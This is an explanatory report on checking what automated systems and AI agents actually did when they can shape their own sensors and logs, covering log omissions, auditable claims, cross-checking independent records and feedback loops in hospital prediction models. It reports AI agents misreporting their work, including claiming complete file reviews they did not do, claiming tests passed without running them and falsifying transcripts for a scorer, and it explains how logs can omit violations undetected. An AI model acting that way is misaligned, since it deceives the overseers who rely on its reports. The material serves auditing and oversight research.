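# Verifying what an automated system did when it can influence the sensors and logs

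## How a system can affect the evidence about what it did

Evidence of what a machine or program did usually comes from sensors, which measure physical quantities, and logs, which software writes to record events as it runs. Automated systems often have some influence over both. A factory controller changes the temperatures and flows that the factory's instruments measure. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by operating software tools, works inside a program that also writes the record of the task. A false account can therefore arise without anybody planning it, and a check that relies on the same sensors and logs may confirm it.

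In a hypothetical plant, a pump pushes liquid from a tank through a pipe, and a controller opens and closes a valve on the pipe. At 14:05 the controller reports that it has closed the valve. Nobody was standing beside the pipe. The only evidence is a flow sensor further along, whose reading fell from 40 litres a minute to zero, and a log entry that the controller itself wrote. At the end of the month, the company that runs the plant publishes a statement that the valve closed every time the safety procedure required it.

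The controller's announcement and the company's monthly statement are both *reports*, meaning statements by a system or its operator about what the system did. The flow reading and the log line are *records*, which are stored data about an event. Every record has a *writer*, the person, organisation or component that creates it and can therefore leave out information or include false information. The controller and the company that runs it are together the *audited party*. An *independent record* covers the same events but has a writer the audited party does not control. The plant in the example has no independent record, such as readings from a neighbouring firm's meter on the same pipe.

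That situation is common among AI agents. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen software frameworks for running agents and found that in every one, only the harness, the program that drives the agent, writes the record. Financial auditors can trace confirmations from third parties into a company's books, but Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an agent's log has no such confirmations by default.

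### From the action to the report

When an automated system operates a valve, the action has a physical effect, a sensor measures that effect, the reading is logged, the log is stored or uploaded, and the result is published in a monthly statement. The account of what the system did can go wrong at any of these steps.

The controller only sends a command to a motor, which should then turn the valve. If sending the command triggers the log entry, "valve closed" means only that the valve was commanded to close. This gap contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a relief valve stuck open on 28 March 1979 while control-room instruments indicated that it was closed. Unaware that cooling water was escaping, the staff took a series of actions that uncovered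 the reactor core. The Institution of Chemical Engineers lists the lack of a position indicator for the valve among the causes, and adds that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for one. The NRC later required plants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room.

A controller can also change the flow itself. Suppose the valve is stiff and stays open, and the controller stops the pump. The sensor and the log both correctly show zero flow, but the valve is still open and the tank will drain as soon as the pump restarts. Inspecting the instruments would not reveal the problem, because the mistake is using flow to infer the valve's position. This is a small example of a feedback loop, in which a system changes the outcome that others later use to judge it.

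People have also distorted evidence by preventing measurements. Ofwat, the economic regulator of water companies in England and Wales, penalised Southern Water after the company discovered that employees, including some senior managers, had deliberately prevented wastewater sampling at its treatment works (Ofwat, 2019). Ofwat and the Environment Agency had therefore received incorrect performance data. Because the samples that would have counted against the company were never taken, no laboratory had to falsify a result.

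A system can also affect how a sensor's signal is converted into a reading. A flow meter converts a raw electrical signal into a number using calibration settings, smoothing and thresholds, so anyone who can change those settings can change the reading. Many meters have a low-flow cut-off, which displays any flow below a chosen level as zero so that electrical noise isn't counted as flow. If the cut-off is three litres a minute, a leak of two litres a minute past the valve is recorded as zero. The controller might have write access to that setting, or a technician might change it during maintenance.

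Errors in a log fall into the three types that Dai and colleagues distinguish. An *omission* leaves something out, as when a controller tries three times to close a valve and logs only the successful attempt. A *rewrite* changes something, such as 14:25 to 14:05. A *fabrication* adds something that never happened, such as a confirmation that no sensor gave. An omission can be hard to detect because every remaining entry can be true. Careful readers also miss many alterations. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 agent records and asked language models and human annotators to judge, one record at a time, whether it was an altered copy. The model that best distinguished altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. The human panel, voting in threes, flagged 37% and 10%. The changes had first passed a test meant to remove obvious ones,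 so cruder alterations would presumably be easier to spot.

An accurate log entry may still be lost. The controller's memory might hold thirty days of data and then overwrite the oldest, so an operator who wants an entry gone needs only to wait. Or the controller might upload its log over a poor connection and discard whatever does not get through. Zhao describes a hypothetical case of lost records in which an agent emails a document that company policy says a person must first approve. The agent's own log contains no approval, and the server log for that hour, where an approval should appear, was lost during a storage migration. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable". Reporting a breach of policy would be an error, because approval may have been given even though the surviving records don't show it.

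The published report depends on how the company defines its terms. The company in the valve example might define a "closure demand" as a command that the valve's motor acknowledged. It would then count unacknowledged commands separately, as communication faults, and the monthly figure would stay at 100%. Every record would be intact and the figure would be correct under that definition, but a reader who took it to mean that the valve reliably closes would be mistaken.

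A system's report can also contradict the records of what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks and compared each final response with the transcript of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file it was asked to review, even though one distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as opened. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading response that either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. A language model sorted the responses into these categories, but missed files were identified from the transcripts alone. Agents that made false claims missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read something from every file.

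*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, also classed 679 cases, or 10.3%, as an agent misstating the actions it had performed. The figure covers only reported failures, so it isn't a rate for agents in general. In both studies, someone could compare the system's account with a separate trace of the work. The plant has no such trace, because the controller that makes the announcement also writes the log.

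### Four causes that can leave the same record

Suppose the valve was open at 14:05, but the stored data show zero flow and the entry "valve closed". At least four sequences of events could explain this mismatch.

One possibility is a fault, where grit has jammed the sensor and a worn gear has left the valve partly open. Nobody gains from the error or knows about it, as at Three Mile Island.

A system can also affect the evidence as a side effect of normal operation. For example, a flow meter's low-flow cut-off, which records small flows as zero, can hide a leak even though an engineer set it years earlier for good reasons. Dai and colleagues found a real example in an unmodified release of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for software repair. When a model's reply contains several tool actions, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts for a single action, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection.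 Rejections for this or one other reason left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. The remaining entries were accurate and orderly, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they kept a second record outside the harness.

In the third history, engineers optimise the controller for a measured score. They tune it, or train it by trial and error, to bring measured flow to zero as fast as possible. Stopping the pump does this faster than turning a stiff valve, so the controller ends up stopping the pump. It need not represent the valve's true position, so it is hard to call the result a lie. As background to their own results, Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes making them less honest. Their experiment measures how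 often agents overclaim, but does not test whether reinforcement learning is the cause.

The last kind of influence is deliberate deception, as when a manager who knows that the valve sticks has a technician raise the cut-off. Southern Water's sampling is another example. Deception and the pursuit of a score can also occur together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that during a security evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026, AI agents falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, in the mistaken belief that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers.

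Honest error is hard to distinguish from deceit. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' accounts of their work with session logs. One agent declared that all tests had passed, but its log contained only file reads and text searches. The paper notes that the agent may well have believed the tests had passed.

In all four histories, someone who relies on the monthly statement faces the same danger of believing the valve is shut when it is open. The remedies differ (repair, a new setting, retraining, prosecution), but nobody can choose among them before finding out that the valve was open, which takes evidence that the controller and its operator could not shape. Verification therefore does not require a theory of motive. Smyth and colleagues took this approach with their measure, which tests only whether an agent did the work it claimed.

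### What happened, why, and whether it should have

Records rarely establish intent, because they store events and seldom reasons. A missing entry leaves the same gap whether someone suppressed it or a program dropped it. Sometimes records do not even establish who acted. In another of Zhao's constructed cases, a mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's log, which carries a valid digital signature, lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log does not cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Only a further record, such as one identifying the program that connected to the gateway, would show who sent it.

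When investigators do establish intent, they tend to draw on more than operational data. Southern Water found its irregularities in November 2017 while collating material for Ofwat, and an internal investigation then found that the measures were deliberate. Even then, the company had limited certainty about particular events. Utility Week's *Breakdown* of the case reports that the company judged it "highly probable" that 99 of 584 events involved an "Artificial No Flow", one of the deliberate practices.

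It helps to separate what the system did from why it did it and whether it should have. Explaining why takes a wider range of material than establishing what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used, and notes that developers and deployers may hold much of this while others lack access to it. Whether the system should have acted as it did depends on a standard outside the records. For example, leaving the valve open at 14:05 may have been right if closing it would have burst the pipe. Zhao accordingly confines audit verdicts to compliance with a stated policy and leaves legal responsibility to a separate judgement. Verification answers what the system did, and the other two questions need that answer first because otherwise people may try to explain or judge an action the system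 never took.

The available methods protect different steps of the chain. Feedback-aware evaluation addresses the effect in the world, where an action changes the outcome used to judge it. Sensor tests check the step from physical effect to reading, for instance by adding small random changes to commands and looking for the expected response. Research on measurement tampering addresses the same step for trained AI models, which may learn to produce good readings without good outcomes. Tamper-evident logs, including hash chains that tie each entry to the one before, reveal changes to existing entries but not events that were never logged. Custody rules cover storage, including whether an entry survives and who can obtain it. Scrutiny of fleet telemetry, the data that deployed machines send to their makers, covers how data is uploaded and how published counts are defined. An independent audit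 can in principle examine every step, but only where it has access and independent records exist. Some claims provably cannot be settled with the available records.

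## When records can settle a claim, and when they cannot

Suppose a firm tells its clients that "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends. Nobody can check this claim as stated because it doesn't specify what counts as approval, which period it covers, or whose records would show an approval. Zhao calls a claim about an agent *auditable* once the parties have specified four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to be auditable, whatever the logs contain.

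Zhao adapts these conditions from assurance work, in which a practitioner checks another party's statement. Before accepting a job under ISAE 3000, an international standard, practitioners ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence. Fixing the terms early matters because an operator who has already seen the data can pick a flattering definition, as the valve company could with "closure demand". Legal duties to keep logs do not prevent this. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but it does not list the records that would settle a particular claim.

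### The email claim and its possible verdicts

Zhao works through the email claim as a teaching case, using constructed records without running an agent. The firm's agent can read one folder of documents, summarise it and email files. Three logs cover what it sends, and the agent writes one of them. An *authorisation server*, a separate program that issues permissions, keeps the second log and records each permission as a *grant*. A mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, keeps the third and records deliveries. For each attachment, it also computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

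The firm's policy, P-7 version 3, requires every external email with an attachment to be covered by a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out, and grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. The auditable claim is that every external email with an attachment that the agent sent from 1 to 31 March 2026 complied with P-7 version 3.

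This is narrower than what the firm told its clients. It leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. A client who took the original statement to mean that someone looks at each email would be mistaken even if the auditor found in the firm's favor.

The auditor can reach three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one authenticated action in its scope broke the policy. If the breach is a missing item, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one conformed. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

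The third verdict comes from earlier work by the same group. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) judged one action at a time as complying with a policy, violating it, or undecidable from the record. A claim about "every email in March" also requires *coverage*, which is evidence that no email is missing from the set the auditor examined.

### Five states of the evidence

Zhao varies what the auditor receives across five states, labelled A to E. In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and allows the agent to email any address, although the task involves a single outside law firm. The configuration establishes what the agent could do, but it contains no emails, so the claim about March is undecidable.

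State B adds the logs for one email, tx-19. The authorisation server logged at 10:02:11 that a user called Alvarez approved a grant for a particular recipient and hash. Four seconds later the gateway logged a delivery to that recipient, and the hash it computed matches the approved one. The agent's entry lists the same grant. Three separately written records agree, so this email met the policy. The March claim is not settled until the auditor has matched every other delivery in the same way.

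In State C, the agent emails an attachment to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation by Alvarez in the agent's chat interface, but no grant. The gateway logged the delivery, and the authorisation server's complete log for the period has no grant covering it. Together, the gateway and server records contradict the March claim, no matter how many other emails were authorised.

The verdict in State C depends on the difference between a confirmation and a grant. Alvarez gives a confirmation by clicking "yes" in the chat window. The agent's own software records the click, so the evidence that the agent was allowed to send the email comes from the agent itself. The same record could appear if a bug treated a timed-out dialog as a "yes" or if the agent filled in the field. To approve a grant, Alvarez signs in to the authorisation server, which records the approved recipient and file in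 a log that the agent can't write to.

IETF (2026), a draft that contributors posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, takes the same position. Confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and software must tie them to a grant from the server. A push notification to the user's phone is one way to do this, and it keeps the user's credentials away from the agent. The draft is unfinished and not binding. Even a perfect grant would not show whether Alvarez read the attachment, and the verdict in State C doesn't show that Alvarez objected to sending it.

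In State D, the server log has been lost, so nobody can now tell whether an approval existed. The agent's entry for that email also lacks the identifier that would link it to entries elsewhere. Zhao has the auditor report the lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict. Without a consequence like this, an operator with something to hide would do better to lose records than to keep them.

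An intact log can still lack the field needed to check a claim. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the policy is undecidable however many events the log holds. For example, a database log that lists every call but leaves out the queries cannot show whether the agent looked up a forbidden customer. The same problem appears in content moderation, where EU law requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict a post. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 published statements of reasons from 25 platforms and found that 18 contained no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule. The count is rough because a language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its work. Still, readers of those 18 statements have little with which to test the decision.

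In State E, the fourth email is missing from the agent's signed log and may have come from a person using the same account. This state is also undecidable. Either State D or State E alone would have left the March claim unsupported, even if the email to the press had never gone out.

### Why identical records force the same verdict

Zhao backs the verdicts with proofs that rest on explicit assumptions. The audited party, here the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. Zhao assumes that this party may leave actions out but never logs an action it did not take. Zhao also assumes that independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorisation server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. The last assumption is that if the server logs an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

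A *world* consists of a possible history of the period and the records it left, which together fit these assumptions. A decision rule is *sound* if it yields "supported" only when the claim holds and "contradicted" only when the claim fails.

The central lemma is that if two worlds have the same records, and a claim holds in one but fails in the other, a sound rule must yield "undecidable" in both. A verdict depends only on *R(w)*, the records in world *w*, so if *R(w₁)* = *R(w₂)*, the rule gives the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim fails, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it holds, which leaves "undecidable".

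In the sticking valve example, the flow reading and log entry are the same whether the valve closed or the controller stopped the pump instead, so no analysis of those two records can reveal the valve's position. A log of the pump's power supply could, because it would differ between the two cases. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies similar reasoning to legal questions about agents. Whether a human was able to intervene depends on who had the authority to stop the action and how much time they had. A log that records only actions doesn't include this information, so nobody can determine the answer from it.

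### Why one violation is enough to refute a claim

The lemma makes it much easier to refute a claim about every email than to support one. For example, the records show an email to the press address. Independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents nothing, so that email went out in every world that has these records. The grant log is complete, so it would contain any grant that covered the email, and it contains none. The claim therefore fails in every such world, and the auditor can correctly answer "contradicted" without looking at another email.

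An auditor may have only the agent's log, in which every email has a valid grant. The claim is true if the agent sent only those emails, but false if it also sent one without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so by the lemma the verdict must be "undecidable". The same argument applies to any records that could omit a violation. Supporting the claim therefore requires independent records that would have shown any violation.

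Zhao derives a parallel result for approvals. If only the audited party's records show that a person approved an email, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved it. An independent record of an approval is also insufficient if it omits a detail the policy requires, such as which file the approval covered.

The asymmetry comes from the word "every". It would reverse if the claim were that the agent emailed the contract to the law firm at least once in March, because one authenticated delivery would support that claim and only complete records for the month could refute it. But companies' assurances about their agents tend to use "every" or "never", and complete records are needed to support those claims.

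Records can carry information about a claim even when they leave it undecidable. Suppose the agent's log would show a violation nine times out of ten if one occurred. A log without violations is then certain if none occurred and has a one-in-ten chance if one did, so it multiplies the odds that none occurred by ten. If the agent hides every violation, a clean log is equally likely either way and leaves the odds unchanged. The value of a clean log thus depends on how reliably the agent records its violations, which is usually what the auditor is trying to find out. Zhao's standard of soundness allows no errors and leaves aside the sampling and tolerance for small misstatements on which professional auditors rely. It marks the limit of what the records can prove, and people may reasonably act on less than proof.

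### Checking one record against another

Operators often respond to doubts about a log by making it tamper-evident, for example with signatures and a hash chain. These measures protect *integrity*, which means that stored entries have not changed since they were written, but not *completeness*, which means that every relevant event has an entry. If the agent never logs an email it sent, the signatures and the chain remain valid. A checkpoint, a short cryptographic summary of the log that another party holds, does not help either, because it covers only the entries the agent submitted. Zhao proves on this basis that signatures, chains and checkpoints cannot justify calling a claim "supported" where an unrecorded violation is possible. When Dai and colleagues made an agent's software write a false log as it ran, the log's hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

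Checks on a record's format have a similar limit. Brandes made 164 faulty variants of three synthetic decision records, each with one defect, and ran them through a standard validator. The validator rejected every variant that lacked a required field and none of the others. A false record with all its fields in place passed every automatic check Brandes devised.

Financial auditors have long checked separately for false entries in a ledger and for missing ones. ISA 315, an international auditing standard, distinguishes *occurrence*, meaning that recorded transactions took place, from *completeness*, meaning that the company recorded every transaction it should have. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, teaches its exam candidates that the two tests run in opposite directions. To test occurrence, the auditor picks sales from the ledger and traces each back to an invoice, a dispatch note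 and a customer's order. To test completeness, the auditor starts with customers' orders and traces them forward to the ledger, because a sale missing from the ledger can't appear in a sample drawn from it.

The same method works for an agent's log if somebody else has recorded the agent's effects. The auditor looks up each log entry in the gateway's record, and then each gateway entry in the agent's log. The entries in this table are hypothetical.

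| Email | Agent's log | Gateway's log | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, to the law firm, hash 9f2c | 10:02, to the law firm, hash 9f2c | The email went out as logged |
| 2 | 11:30, to the law firm, hash 41ab | 11:30, to the law firm, hash 77d0 | An email went out, but with a different file |
| 3 | 13:15, to the law firm, hash c803 | No entry | Occurrence is in doubt |
| 4 | No entry | 15:40, to a newspaper, hash 5e1b | Completeness is in doubt |

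Checking only whether the agent's log entries match the gateway's log would catch emails 2 and 3 but miss email 4, which is the most likely to matter. Email 2 shows why both logs need to record the hash as well as the time and recipient. Even if all four emails matched perfectly, the auditor would still need the grant log to check whether they were approved. An email absent from both logs would not appear in the comparison.

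When two records disagree, finding out why takes further work. In Connecticut, analysts compared the traffic-stop records that state police officers submitted for monitoring racial profiling with the court system's records of infractions. Any ticket an officer reported should also have appeared in the court records. Connecticut Public (2023) reported that the analysts reviewed more than 800,000 infractions over seven years and had "a high level of confidence" that at least 25,966 records were false. They put the upper figure at 58,553. According to the advocacy group ACLU of Connecticut, in *Connecticut State Police Fake Traffic Ticket Scandal*, the comparison also showed that police had underreported at least 2.5% of records.

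Many of the officers had an innocent explanation. According to *Officials* (Alarcon, 2023), the authorities cleared 25 of the 130 flagged troopers because of duplicate badge numbers, much the same problem as the shared email account in State E. An independent investigation (Finn Dixon Herling, 2024) then concluded that intentional falsification among active officers was "far more limited" than the audit had suggested. Of 81 active officers under suspicion, the investigators thought 74 unlikely to have engaged in intentional misconduct, and the cases of the other seven went to internal affairs (New England News Collaborative, 2024). The investigation did not overturn the finding that the data were seriously inaccurate, but it showed that an unmatched record was not enough to conclude that an officer had been dishonest.

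### When the assumptions fail

Real logs will not always meet Zhao's assumptions, but the impossibility results hold even when they don't. A set of records is undecidable when the claim is true in some possible worlds that fit the records and false in others. Dropping an assumption adds possible worlds and removes none, so undecidable records stay undecidable. A verdict that the claim is true or false can fail, however, because the claim may have a different truth value in one of the added worlds.

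*An action may bypass the gateway.* If the agent can reach a webmail site through its browser, it can send files that the gateway never handles. The auditor then cannot support the claim, but the email to the press in State C still contradicts it, whatever else the agent sent. The firm could block other routes out of its network, but the auditor would then need evidence that the block worked throughout March. Or the firm could restrict the claim to emails that pass through the gateway. The auditor could then support it, but clients would learn less from it.

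*An independent writer may make mistakes.* The effect depends on which log is wrong. If the gateway crashes and loses ten minutes of deliveries, the log may be missing a violation, so the auditor can no longer support the claim. Violations elsewhere in the log still count. If the authorisation server silently loses a grant, an approved email looks like a breach, and a verdict of "contradicted" may be wrong. In State D, by contrast, the auditor knew that the server's log had a gap. Before reporting a missing entry as a violation, an auditor therefore needs evidence that the log would contain the entry if the event had happened. Numbering grants consecutively would expose some losses. Nian and colleagues regard the measurement problem as open, but suggest marking the start and end of phases such as approval so that auditors can distinguish a step that never happened from one that was not recorded.

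*Two writers may share a fault.* If each log independently loses one entry in 100, both lose the same entry about once in 10,000. If half of each log's losses come from a server that both logs use, both lose the same entry at least once in 200, or about 50 times as often. Comparing the logs cannot detect these shared losses, so their agreement cannot support a claim that no violation occurred. A violation that does appear in the logs still counts, unless the shared fault also removed the record of the permission for that action. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) has the same limit. It deleted tool calls from the traces of agents working on synthetic bookkeeping problems, then compared what was left with a second record from the component that dispatches the calls. In 144 comparisons from 48 runs, it caught every deletion and flagged no unchanged trace. The paper cautions that this method could still miss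 an omission common to both records or an external effect that neither captures. It did not test observation from outside the system.

*The writers may collude.* In Zhao's model the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it, so the firm's own IT department can be an independent writer. That may satisfy the firm's managers. It gives less assurance to a client or regulator checking the whole firm, because the firm controls all three logs and could remove an email from each. The auditor then has no independent record, so the records cannot support the claim. If the colluders only hide violations, a verdict of "contradicted" is still reliable, because any violation left in the logs did happen. But colluders who wanted to blame an employee could make that verdict wrong too, by deleting the record of a genuine grant.

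An outsider could ask for the recipients' mail records, preferably from the recipients themselves. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US audit regulator's standard on evidence, treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. An outside record can also change on its way through the company. For audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to find out how the company received and processed electronic information from outside before giving it to them. Auditors must also test either whether the company modified the information or the controls that should prevent this. The same concern applies to the email case, where the firm's staff export both the grant log and the gateway's log.

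*The audited party may invent entries.* Zhao assumes that it does not, but agents do sometimes report work they never did. A finding of contradiction still holds if independent records establish both the action and who took it. In State C, the gateway shows that an email left an account, but only the agent's own entry ties the email to the agent. If that entry could be false, a person using the same account might have sent the attachment, and the verdict becomes "undecidable", as in State E. In both states, the remedy is for the gateway to record which program connected to it. A finding of support still holds if it rests wholly on independent records of every email and every grant, because the auditor can then ignore the agent's log.

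*Somebody else may use an approver's account.* A colleague at an unlocked laptop could approve a grant in Alvarez's name. The server would record the approval as Alvarez's, and an email that nobody with authority had approved would seem to comply. This possibility undermines evidence that an email complied, but it does not affect findings of a violation based on a missing grant.

Nobody yet knows how often auditors using this method would reach a wrong verdict. Zhao did not measure this, but proposes doing so by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting fields or whole logs, re-signing a trimmed copy of the agent's log, and counting how often auditors report a violation when the correct verdict is "undecidable".

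## Feedback loops in which a system changes the outcomes it is judged by

Complete, accurate and independent records can still mislead people about how well a system works, because the system's output may have changed the recorded outcomes. Suppose a hospital uses a model that alerts doctors to patients who are about to deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags 80 of those 100, along with 20 who would have stayed well. Doctors treat every flagged patient, and the treatment prevents 60 of the 80 deteriorations.

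The hospital then calculates the model's *precision*, the share of flagged patients who deteriorated, and its *sensitivity*, the share of deteriorating patients whom the model had flagged.

| | If nobody acts on the alerts | If doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Apparent precision | 80% | 20% |
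| Apparent sensitivity | 80% (80 of 100) | 50% (20 of 40) |

The model made the same predictions in both columns. It looks much worse in the second because the hospital counts each prevented deterioration as a false alarm.

Another hospital with a much worse model could have identical records. Its model flags 100 patients, only 20 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses 20 others who would. Its treatment has no effect, so 20 of the 100 flagged patients and 20 of the 900 unflagged patients deteriorate, as in the first hospital. By Zhao's lemma about identical records, neither hospital can determine from these figures alone which model it has. A manager who treated the figures as a measure of the model's accuracy might switch off the good model.

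The effect can also make a model look better than it is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted survival chance of at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. After the developers retrain the model on deaths like this one, its estimate for such patients falls to 0%. The prediction now fits the records perfectly because they include no such patients who received ECMO and might have survived.

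*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models whose measured performance holds up after deployment even though their use harms patients. It also finds that when a model becomes worse at separating patients who have the outcome from those who don't, the decline may indicate that its use is helping patients.

### What studies of hospital data have found

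No hospital can observe how its treated patients would have fared without treatment, so researchers have often studied the distortion by simulation. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, started with a published model that uses electronic health records. They relabelled some flagged but untreated patients as treated. If a relabelled patient had suffered the adverse outcome, they removed that outcome from the data with a set probability, as though the treatment had worked. They then scored the model's original predictions against the edited outcomes. Two standard measures of accuracy, the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves, fell significantly as treatment became more frequent and more effective.

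In a separate simulation, the model's true accuracy stayed constant while its alerts led doctors to treat more patients. When the probability of treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and measured precision by about 65%. A 65% error would make a true precision of 80% look like 28%. The study is a preprint, and its figures depend on assumptions about how often doctors would act and how well the treatment would work. They show how large the distortion can get, but it could be much smaller in a real hospital.

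*The early warning paradox* (Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of the problem in real records from King's College Hospital in London. Haemoglobin alone predicted death within 24 hours no better than chance, while age alone did far better. Low haemoglobin can be a sign of a haemorrhage, which doctors can treat, but they can't treat age. Ellis and colleagues conclude that a warning sign can look useless in past data because doctors respond to it successfully. Their experiment was deliberately simple and had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of haemoglobin's poor result comes from treatment.

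The same problem affects comparisons between an old warning system and a proposed replacement. If the old system's warning led doctors to save a patient, the data show that the patient survived, and a new model trained on those data learns to rate similar patients as low-risk. The new model may then be best at identifying patients nobody could have saved.

A hospital can't assume that falling accuracy means its alerts are working. Ellis and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury changed what clinicians did, but neither trial found a benefit to patients. At the non-teaching hospitals in one trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the others.

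### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the effect a general definition. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Machine learning normally assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution *D*, which describes how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with *D(θ)*, the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters *θ*. A loss function *ℓ* gives each prediction a score, and worse errors score higher. The *performative risk* of the model is its expected loss on the cases that arise once it is in use:

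PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)], where *Z* ~ *D(θ)*

*Z* stands for a single case, with its features and its outcome, and E for the average over all such cases.

In the hospital example, let each wrong prediction have a loss of 1 and each correct one a loss of 0. If nobody acts on the alerts, the model makes 20 false alarms and misses 20 patients, so its average loss is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. Once doctors act on them, 60 flagged patients who would have deteriorated stay well, which raises the number of false alarms to 80. The model still misses 20 patients, so the performative risk is 100 in 1,000, or 10%.

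Performative risk therefore measures how well a model predicts outcomes that its deployment has influenced, not whether those outcomes are better or worse as a result. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework doesn't include the case where nobody deploys the model. Without that baseline, the framework cannot define the effect of deployment, which is what the hospital most needs to know.

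Developers who see a model's accuracy drop often retrain it on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues study the effect of doing this repeatedly. Under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model causes only a limited change in the data, the process settles on a *performatively stable* model. Such a model has the lowest possible loss on the distribution it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Stability does not certify accuracy, because a model can help cause the outcomes it predicts. The ECMO model is also stable once it predicts 0% survival and everyone it describes dies without treatment.

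A stable model also need not have the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time without the forecast's influence, and every ten points by which the forecast exceeds 50% add two points to the true chance. The stable forecast is 75%, which makes the true chance 75% as well. Using their formula, the forecast with the lowest performative risk is about 83%, which makes the true chance about 77%. This forecast overstates the true chance, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it pushes the coin further towards heads, making it easier to predict. A developer who minimises performative risk may therefore improve the score by steering people.

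Retraining can also spread the problem from one model to another. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, using 130,000 critical-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. They examined retraining a model after use, building a new model where one was already in use, and running two at once, according to Belli's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). Using the models could alter the conditions they had been trained on and make them perform worse. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track which individuals the predictions affected. A hospital with such a list can tell which outcomes a model might have altered, but not what would have happened otherwise.

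### Outcomes that nobody observes

The hospital example is a case of *outcome performativity*, in which a prediction about an individual changes what happens to that individual. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then help those students. If the help works, the predictions will turn out to be wrong, which is what the schools want.

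In *selective observation*, the system determines which cases are observed. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, treat this as separate from feedback loops in which a prediction changes the outcome. One lending model can produce both. Raising an applicant's interest rate may cause a default that would not otherwise have happened, while refusing another applicant leaves a gap in the data. Even if every record of an approved loan is correct, the bank cannot use those records to show that its refusals were right. A carmaker has the same kind of gap in its data when its vehicles fail to transmit some crashes.

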